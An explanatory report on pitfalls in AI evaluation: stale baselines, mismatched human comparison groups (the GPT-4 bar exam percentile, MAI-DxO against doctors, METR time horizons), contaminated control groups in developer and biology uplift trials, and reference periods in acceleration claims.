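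The best standard-setup score rose by almost 10 points a month on average, so by the drift formula g × a, a three-month-old figure could be nearly 30 points too low. This estimate is rough because progress on a new test is rarely linear, and one model release can account for most of it. The claim that "no AI system can do this" therefore needs a date, and preferably a check against the newest models before anyone repeats it.

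### Reasons to keep old rivals and tests

Keeping an old baseline lets researchers compare systems tested years apart. A frozen version of Stockfish, run with the same settings on the same hardware, is the same opponent every year, whereas the newest development version changes constantly. Fixed tests have the same advantage, which Kapoor and colleagues accept losing in the messier real-world evaluations they recommend alongside benchmarks. When an AI system can search the internet, for example, the same task may be easier a year later because someone has posted the solution.

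Long use doesn't necessarily spoil a test, either. Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse had caused little or no overfitting on several popular datasets and in more than 100 public competitions. Overfitting here means that researchers gradually select methods that suit the particular test questions. But these studies mostly concerned classification tasks, and they predate today's language models, which train on much of the web. They are evidence that researchers can safely score many models on the same test, but they don't show that the test stays reliable once models have trained on its answers.

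Cost is also a constraint. It limited Limozin and colleagues to one run of each of the two rival methods they rebuilt, compared with three for their own baselines. Writing good new test questions by hand is slow and expensive. Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for ordinary prediction tasks, though, since Ellington and colleagues got strong baselines from scripts limited to half an hour.

These arguments justify keeping an old rival or test for rankings and long-run trends, provided that the test still distinguishes between the systems and none of them has trained on the answers. They don't justify using the old result to estimate how much better a new system is than what people can get today. Researchers can also keep an old test while comparing new systems with an up-to-date rival. In the graph-learning papers, Ritzert found understated scores less often on a family of datasets with a maintained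 public leaderboard, where researchers could look up the best current result on the same test.

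## Human comparison groups that do not match the claim

To compare an AI system with people, an evaluator has to decide whom to recruit, how much to pay them, what they may use and how to mark their answers. Each of these choices affects the human score, but in published comparisons the participants are often identified only as "humans" or "experts".

### How evaluators build a human baseline

A human baseline can depend heavily on who takes the test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, according to figures collected by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group. A system that scores 70% is well above the student but well below the medallist.

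Two groups of experts can also score differently on the same test. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the experts in the original study scored 81.2%, but PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited later scored 69.7%. A model that scored 75% would be about 6 points below the first group and 5 points above the second. Part of the difference probably comes from how GPQA's creators chose the Diamond questions. They favoured questions that their experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had not, so new experts were likely to score somewhat lower because of regression to the mean. The selection also lowered the non-experts' score to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

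Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. A fixed fee per task rewards finishing quickly, while an hourly wage doesn't, and a bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to check their work. Rules about tools are harder to get right. If the answers are online, the evaluator may have to ban internet searches, but professionals search the internet at work, so the ban makes them perform worse than they would on the job.

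The evaluator also has to combine the individual results. If k people each solve a problem with probability p, independently of one another, then:

chance that at least one solves it = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If five people each have a 20% chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 67%. The real increase is smaller because people tend to fail on the same problems, but it can still be large. On ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, crowd workers averaged 77%, while a human panel scored 98%. An AI system that scored 90% would beat the average crowd worker but not the panel. Comparing a panel with one attempt by an AI system favours the people, which is fair only if the claim is about what a group can do together.

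### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Examiners score it out of 400, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work, and the most common pass mark is 270. GPT-4's reported score was 298.

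In *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of GPT‑4’s reported percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report didn't explain where its figure came from. The researchers who had run the simulated exam wrote a draft paper that mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and the February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

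Most people who take the February bar exam are repeat takers, because candidates who fail in July can try again then. In Illinois in February 2021, there were 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. Repeat takers also pass less often, at 35% in February 2023 compared with 62% for first-time takers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the typical February candidate but only about 16 above the typical July candidate.

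Martínez then compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam (percentile) | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| All July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, and leaving them out gives:

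percentile among those who passed = (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) = 45%

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the value in its own table for a score of 300.)

The first two rows come from Illinois score charts. The other two are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution for first-time takers. Martínez assumed a bell-shaped distribution, took its average from official data and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. These estimates could be off by several points, which is small compared with the 45-point drop from the first row to the last.

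"Top 10% of test takers" was therefore roughly true of one February sitting in Illinois. Many readers probably took it to mean that GPT-4 was better than nine out of ten lawyers, but that claim requires a comparison with people who passed. GPT-4 was below the middle of that group, and far below it on written work. Its written score is also doubtful, because Martínez found problems with how the graders had marked the essays. When he repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, close to the original 75.7%.

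Far stronger models replaced GPT-4 long ago, but the same mistake can be made with any model. Martínez also points out that people take the exam without books, while a model has absorbed much of the relevant law in training. Microsoft's tests of a diagnostic system show how much a similar restriction can matter.

### MAI-DxO and the doctors without books

MAI-DxO is a program that has a language model play a panel of five doctors, who suggest diagnoses, challenge each other and choose tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model, which has the full case file, supplies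 the findings. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

For the human baseline, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the original cases are online. The doctors got 19.9% of cases right on average and the best got 41%, while the most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5%.

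The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, whereas the AI system's 85.5% score covers all 304. This mismatch probably didn't favor the AI system, because Nori and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* that tested doctors with and without reference materials. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the journal cases, while doctors scored 36.1% with reference materials and 22% without. Microsoft also added 325 emergency department cases, on which the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The doctors had reference materials for these cases too, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

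| Study and cases | Reference materials | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases | no | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 |
| 2026, journal cases | no | 83.2% | 22% | 61.2 |
| 2026, journal cases | yes | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| 2026, emergency cases | yes | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

In the 2026 study, the doctors scored 14 points higher with reference materials, which narrowed their gap with the AI system by nearly a quarter. The ratio between the two scores fell from 3.8 to 2.3, so the headline "up to four times more accurate" depends on doctors who couldn't look anything up. Switching to the emergency cases narrowed the gap by another 13.6 points, almost 11 because the doctors did better and about 3 because the system did worse. Together, the two changes removed 45% of the gap, while the AI system's score hardly changed.

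The doctors' score rose 16.2 points between the two studies, from 19.9% in 2025 to 36.1% with reference materials in 2026. But doctors without those materials scored 22% in the 2026 study, so about two of the 16.2 points must have another cause. The AI system also changed between the studies, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. The 14-point difference within the 2026 study measures the benefit of reference materials only if the doctors in the two conditions were equally good and saw equally hard cases.

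The emergency cases are more typical than the journal cases, but they don't represent everyone who goes to an emergency department. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that they came from records of patients who were later admitted to the hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Patients whom doctors examined and sent home are missing, so the test can't detect whether a system would overdiagnose serious disease in them.

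The emergency answer key also had errors. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the reference diagnoses and corrected 13 (18%). If the unreviewed diagnoses were wrong equally often, even a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82%, and MAI-DxO would be almost perfect. That is hard to believe, so errors in the unreviewed diagnoses are probably rarer or less serious. As with other faulty answer keys, any such errors probably shrink the measured gap.

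An earlier study of real emergency patients found that AI led doctors by 12 to 17 points, much less than 33.5, but it tested an older model on a different task, and its human baseline was two doctors. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the triage notes for 76 cases from a Boston emergency department. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model reached an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, while the two attending doctors did so in 55% and 50%, a difference between them of about four cases.

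None of the doctors in the *Science* comparison was a specialist, and each worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams would normally handle the hardest cases. The baseline is reasonably close to a remote clinic with one general practitioner but not to a university hospital, and Microsoft has no measurement of how a hospital team would do on these cases. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence", but supporting that claim would require a comparison with a hospital team.

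The doctors are also the wrong baseline for judging Microsoft's own contribution. UA.News reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with a short prompt and no simulated panel. Adding the panel raised the score by about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case, but it made no significant difference to either in the emergency cases. Most of the system's lead over the doctors therefore came from the language model.

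### Working times behind METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses people as a measuring scale. It records how long people need for a task and then checks whether AI models can complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the fitted curve has roughly this form:

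chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The exponent β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when the human time t equals the horizon h. If every human time in the data were twice as long, the same successes and failures would give a horizon twice as long, so an error in the human times carries over to the horizon.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. They knew their field but usually not the particular code or project. A company's own engineers don't have to spend the first hours learning their way around the code.

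In a small check of this effect in the same study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a few real issues in METR's own software. If those ratios held for all tasks, a model with a ten-hour horizon in contractor time would have a horizon of between 33 minutes and two hours in maintainer time. A few issues in one organisation's software can't establish the ratio for other work, but a manager shouldn't expect a ten-hour horizon to cover ten hours of an experienced employee's work on familiar code. The ten-hour figure is more accurate for a contractor or a new employee.

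METR averaged only the times of people who succeeded, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose ten people try a task, four finish in about four hours, and six give up after eight. METR would record a four-hour task, although most of the group would have needed more than eight hours, if they could do it at all. Because the task's length is underestimated, a model that completes it gets a horizon that is too low. The problem is likely to be worst for long tasks, where more people give up. An evaluator could reduce it by treating each abandoned attempt as a minimum time, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

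These two errors won't reliably cancel out, because one depends on how much background knowledge a job needs and the other on how often people give up. If both errors affect all models equally, the ratio between two models' horizons is still valid.

### Average people, experts and the best experts

The date on which AI reaches "human level" depends on which humans the claim is about. If the best model has a capability of C today and models gain r points a year on the same scale, they reach a human group at level H after this many years:

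time to crossing = (H − C) ÷ r

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put numbers on this using the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. Such an index combines scores from many tests to place models on a single scale, including models that never took the same test. The Lab entered groups of people as if they were models:

| Group | Position | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | late 2022 |
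| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet reached by GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

Skilled generalists were just below Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and domain experts were level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a year later. The best models were therefore gaining about one point a year. At that rate, a claim about top performers would come true about two years later than the same claim about domain experts. Misplacing a group by a quarter of a point would shift the date for that group by three months.

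The positions could easily be wrong by more than that, because most groups have only two to four scores. The Lab lists two scores for top performers on technical tests, one from a top player on GeoBench, a test of guessing locations from images, and one from the olympiad medallist. The medallist's 90% covers all levels of MATH, but the Lab uses it for the hardest level alone, where a person would probably score lower. The creators of the knowledge test MMLU estimated the experts' score rather than measuring it.

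When the Lab put all 38 tests on the single scale, average people came out above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and used to be hard for AI models, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The Lab restored the expected order by removing eight tests and limiting its claim to technical and scientific skills. It also tried filling in missing data with invented but plausible scores, which moved most expert groups back above average people. The table therefore can't support a claim that AI passed the average person overall in late 2022.

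The forecast for top performers is also out of date. It starts too low because GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, and OpenAI and its rivals have since released much stronger ones.

### Whether a flawed baseline is better than none

Expert baselines are expensive, and they get more expensive as AI systems improve. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The work also takes months, during which the tasks may become too easy for new models. Some of the people evaluators want to recruit, such as software developers, are no longer willing to work without AI.

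Nori and colleagues call their rough human baseline a "first-order approximation" and argue that it still points to possible gains, especially for doctors in remote or poorly equipped places. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gave a similar answer to a reader who objected that average people and experts still have jobs. It said that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had scored lower than the leading models. It added that this result was about closed-ended test questions and didn't mean that models could replace the experts.

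As with historical controls in medicine, a rough baseline is good enough when the gap is larger than any plausible error. MAI-DxO's lead over generalists is that large. The best doctor in the 2025 study scored 41% without reference materials. Adding the 14 points that came with reference materials in the later study gives 55%, still 28 points below MAI-DxO's 83%. The baseline therefore shows that the system beats individual generalists on these simulated cases. It can't be used to estimate the gap between the system and a team of specialists, because the sample included no such team.

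The 90th percentile reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam left readers less well informed than the score alone would have. GPT-4 scored 298, and 270 was usually enough to pass. The percentile came from a February sitting with many repeat takers, and if readers had known this, they could have guessed that it was too high. OpenAI's technical report made the problem worse by describing its percentiles as conservative.

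A rough baseline is also less useful when the result is close. A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond is ahead of one group of experts and behind the other, so whether it is "better than experts" depends on which group the evaluator chose. Wei and colleagues concluded in a 2025 review that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support robust comparisons with AI. With a limited budget, an evaluator may learn more from testing the right people on a random fifth of the tasks than from testing whoever is available on all of them, although the human average would be less precise. For the fifty long tasks, this would take 640 hours instead of 3,200.

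## Control groups when AI is already in use

A randomised trial can measure uplift only if its control group works without AI. That was easy to arrange when few people used AI. Now participants may refuse to give it up, use it secretly or come across it in a web search, and random assignment alone can't prevent this.

### METR's two developer trials

In early 2025, METR could still recruit experienced programmers who were willing to do half their work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's study of 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average,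 and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

The developers described their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't pick easier ones for either condition. Screen recordings let METR check whether they followed the rules. The outcome was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved 20%. Their main AI tool was Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

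METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and a wider range of projects. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

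METR thinks the second trial understates the speed-up because it missed many of the developers and tasks that would have gained the most from AI. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. When METR surveyed developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people who rely on AI less reason to accept working without it.

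Let q be the share of work that developers hold back, measured in unaided hours. If AI saves a share s of the time on submitted tasks and w on withheld ones, then:

time saved on all work = (1 − q) × s + q × w

For example, if AI saves 10% on submitted tasks and 60% on withheld ones, and developers withhold a fifth of their work, the trial finds a saving of 10% although the true saving is 20%. The survey doesn't give the share of work withheld, because its figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks. METR thinks only a minority of tasks are missing.

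TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate the size of the bias in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found a time saving of 6% across METR's data, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. TFD then estimated an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the sample. The true figure could be lower, because half is probably too many, or higher, because the missing tasks could have larger gains than any in the sample.

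Some developers were less likely to finish a task when randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining times without AI are too short, which also makes AI look less useful. The recorded times were also unreliable because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, an error that could make AI look either more or less useful.

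The two trials don't reliably measure how much AI tools improved, either. Only 10 of the 16 original developers returned, all of them still willing to work without AI for a third of the earlier pay. The interval for their results also overlaps with the first trial's, between +2% and +9%. METR believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

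### Six alternative designs

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Each avoids some of these problems, but at a cost.

| Design | What it would fix | What it would worsen or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More developers would accept the ban and follow it | Higher cost per hour, and less evidence about long projects |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | No control group, and people choose where to use AI |
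| Questionnaires | They reach people who would refuse a trial | People misjudge their own speed |
| Fixed tasks set by the investigators | Developers can't hold tasks back | Less realistic work, and developers can still refuse to join |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No unaided workers needed | They measure what an agent can do, not how much it helps a person |
| Assigning whole developers, not single tasks, to a condition | Less selective submission of tasks | More refusals and less precise results |

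The last design is less precise because each developer works in only one condition, so differences in skill between developers no longer cancel out. It would also require the control group to give up AI for all of their tasks, when giving it up for half was already too much for some developers. Fixed tasks with good pay look more promising, but the investigators would have to choose the tasks, and that choice can change the result considerably.

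### What "without AI" means when the work has changed

METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, a gain of 50%.

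The increase in the value of the work should lie between the two if people divide their time sensibly. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by about 41%, since √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) ≈ 1.41. The range widens as AI gets faster. When METR assumed that AI made code changes five times as fast instead of twice as fast, the three gains became 67%, 124% and 200%.

Having a control group do today's tasks without AI overstates AI's value, because people without AI would have chosen different tasks. Using tasks from 2021 instead understates it. METR thinks the tasks in its own trials were somewhere in between.

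METR's later estimates have no randomised control group. In December 2026, METR's home page still featured the early-2025 trial and no newer randomised trial of developers. In February, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of AI-assisted programming by seven of its staff and guess how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but METR calls this a "soft upper bound" on the real uplift. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own similar estimate, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

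METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR could inspect the public work of two respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains in value, and concluded that both had overstated them. Workers at Anthropic gave even higher figures in informal polls, up to 12 times faster in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

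Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but the result depends on what the investigator counts. METR (2026) estimated the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from an eightfold rise in the code they produced. In the simplest version of its model:

uplift = (growth in code output)^β

where β is the weight of coding in the researchers' work. If coding made up a third of it, eight times as much code would mean an uplift of 8^(1/3), or twofold.

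Even that could be too high if much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. A study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and Wharton found that AI agents raised lines of code by 741%, proposed code changes by 65%, and software releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

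METR recorded its developers' screens, but many studies recruit paid participants online, where nobody can watch them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. Survey companies supplied the participants, who had to answer a boss's email about a business problem and could earn up to about $18 in gift cards for a good reply. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant, and the rest were told not to use outside help.

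The software saved every draft once a minute and noted when a participant left the page. In the control group, 31% left it. Cruces and colleagues judged that 13% of the group had used AI. Six percent left direct traces, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation in the answer. The other 7% had left the page and then added as much text at once as people with the assistant typically did. The real share could be higher, since someone who read an AI answer on a phone and typed it in would pass both checks. It could also be lower if some people pasted in text they had written themselves in another program.

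Hidden use makes the two groups more alike. If u_T is the share of the treatment group that uses AI and u_C the share of the control group, and AI helps all users equally, then:

measured uplift = (u_T − u_C) × effect of using AI

share of the uplift that hidden use conceals = u_C ÷ u_T

Among participants with less education, 81% of the treatment group used the assistant and about 11% of the control group cheated, so the study underestimated the uplift by about 14%. Their scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations, but the gain would have been about 1.44 if no one in the control group had cheated. For the more educated participants, the shares were 86% and 15%, and the same correction raises the gain from 0.83 to about 1.01.

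Bonuses for good answers can therefore backfire, because they also give control participants a reason to cheat.

Some control participants use AI without meaning to, because search engines now show AI-written answers above the links. In METR's first trial, developers could use search engines even when AI was forbidden, and Becker and colleagues note that search engines sometimes run on AI "under the hood". This unintended use makes the measured effect of AI smaller, whether AI helps people or slows them down. It probably mattered little in METR's trial, where developers worked on code they knew well, but it could matter a lot in a study where people mainly look things up.

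Investigators can block AI answers, but they can't block everything AI has already written. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that online content increasingly comes from AI and that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. It notes that some studies limit controls to "2023 level online resources". This restriction gives a cleaner comparison with no AI, but it leaves controls with a worse internet than people outside the study have. A reader who takes the result as the gain over today's ordinary tools will overestimate that gain.

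### People who are out of practice

A control group that fully complies with a ban on AI can still do worse than a similar group would have done in 2021, because people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. One developer in METR's second trial compared programming without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This bias increases the measured uplift, since part of the gap between the groups comes from skills that AI use has weakened.

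The evidence for such a loss is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had relied on AI did worse afterwards without it, but found no such decline in their own study. After the main task, everyone answered further questions without AI, and those who had used the assistant did at least as well as the control group. But the whole session took about 21 minutes, so the study couldn't measure the effects of a year of AI use. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. An investigator can't use impressions like these to work out how many points to add to a control group's score.

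The lower score is still the right baseline for some decisions. A company that wants to know what would happen if its AI tools failed tomorrow should test its staff as they are now, even if they are out of practice. To estimate what AI has added since 2021, it would need people who have kept up their skills without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find.

### Biology trials with internet-only controls

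Safety researchers use similar trials to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students answered written questions. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half had GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI chose internet-only controls to measure the improvement over existing resources, and in January 2024 it treated "the internet" as a fair description of those resources.

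Two studies published in February 2026 used the same kind of control group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the 76 in the control group had only the internet. They could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked chatbots, messaging apps and AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

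The main outcome was completing a sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) succeeded. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, so they overestimated the baseline almost threefold. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis of all five tasks in the study, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

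AI made a much larger difference on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions, and 47 others each worked in one. Controls used Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The researchers couldn't rule out secret AI use on other devices, but most participants in the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus, so they had little reason to cheat.

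By the time such a trial appears, both of its groups may be out of date. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work ended. GPT-5 had arrived only about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the AI group did most of its work with older models. Meanwhile, an internet without AI had become a poorer description of what ordinary people use. If Y is the AI group's result and B the control group's, then:

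old uplift − current uplift = (B_now − B_then) − (Y_now − Y_then)

Knowing that models have improved is not enough to tell whether an old uplift figure is too high or too low. Suppose that in an old trial the AI group solved 30% of tasks and the control group 20%, an uplift of 10 points. Ordinary resources now have some AI built in, which raises the control figure to 28%. If the newest model raises the AI group's figure to 45%, the current uplift is 17 points and the old trial understates it by 7. If it raises that figure only to 33%, the current uplift is 5 points and the old trial overstates it by 5.

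### Whether to give up the no-AI condition

OpenAI's 2024 study treated risk as improvement over existing resources. Those resources now include capable AI models, so by the same principle, new studies should give their control groups access to such models rather than copy the 2024 control group. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and list control groups that don't match the relevant counterfactual among the main problems. They judge that earlier fields had similar problems, but that the usual remedies don't work well enough for AI.

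But "current tools" is hard to define as a baseline. The tools can change during a trial, as they did in both 2026 biology studies, and some people use them much more than others. In the Argentine study, 68% of the less educated participants and 77% of the more educated ones had used AI before. If controls can use whatever they like, the result depends on how many of them are experienced AI users. In biology, investigators also have to decide whether to give controls public models with their safeguards or, like the AI group in the laboratory trial, models with some of the safeguards switched off.

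A comparison with current tools also requires a larger trial, because the difference between two AI tools is usually smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 5-point gain takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point gain. The laboratory trial was already too small to detect a moderate effect against controls without AI.

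Investigators still need the no-AI condition to measure how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do. Safety rules may call for either comparison, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the human baseline includes AI assistance.

How well a no-AI control condition still works depends on the participants. It worked well in the laboratory trial, where novices used supervised devices and only 5% of the controls reported any AI use. It worked poorly for METR's developers, who had their own work to finish and could decline to join. For professionals like them, a current-tools control group is now more reliable, even though investigators can use it to answer only a narrower question. Those who need both answers can add a third group, but with 150 participants that leaves 50 in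 each group instead of 75.

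## Reference periods in claims about the speed of AI progress

A randomised trial compares two groups of people over the same months. A claim that AI progress "has doubled" compares two stretches of time:

acceleration = current growth rate ÷ growth rate in the reference period

If progress was unusually slow in the reference period, the acceleration looks too large. Suppose the best models gained 25 points a year on some index from January 2022 to mid-2023, 15 a year from then until the end of 2024, and 30 a year since. The pace has doubled compared with the slow 18 months, but it is only 1.5 times the three-year average of 20 points a year. Both calculations are correct, but someone who hears "doubled" will probably assume that 15 points a year was normal. If 20 was normal, "doubled" overstates the speedup by a third.

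### How a capability index works

Old tests saturate and new ones are too hard for old models, so analysts measure growth over several years with a capability index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI described how it builds one. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, and compares these to the Elo ratings that chess players and chess puzzles can both have.

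Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The ARC-AGI and WeirdML tests both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

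Software estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Two models with no tests in common can still be compared if other models and tests connect them. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes contain little information about a model's capability. The method doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise in the index over time comes from the scores and isn't assumed in advance.

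The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. This choice doesn't affect claims about acceleration. If the two anchors were set twice as far apart, both growth rates would double and their ratio would stay the same.

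Uneven stretching of the scale is a more serious problem. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 120, 135 and 165. The yearly gain has doubled from 15 points to 30. Another scale could rank the models in the same order but score them 120, 140 and 160, which would make the gain 20 points in both years, with no acceleration. Epoch AI's S-shaped curve determines which scale is used, but a point near 160 may still differ in practical value from a point near 120. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes a chart that converts it into expected test scores.

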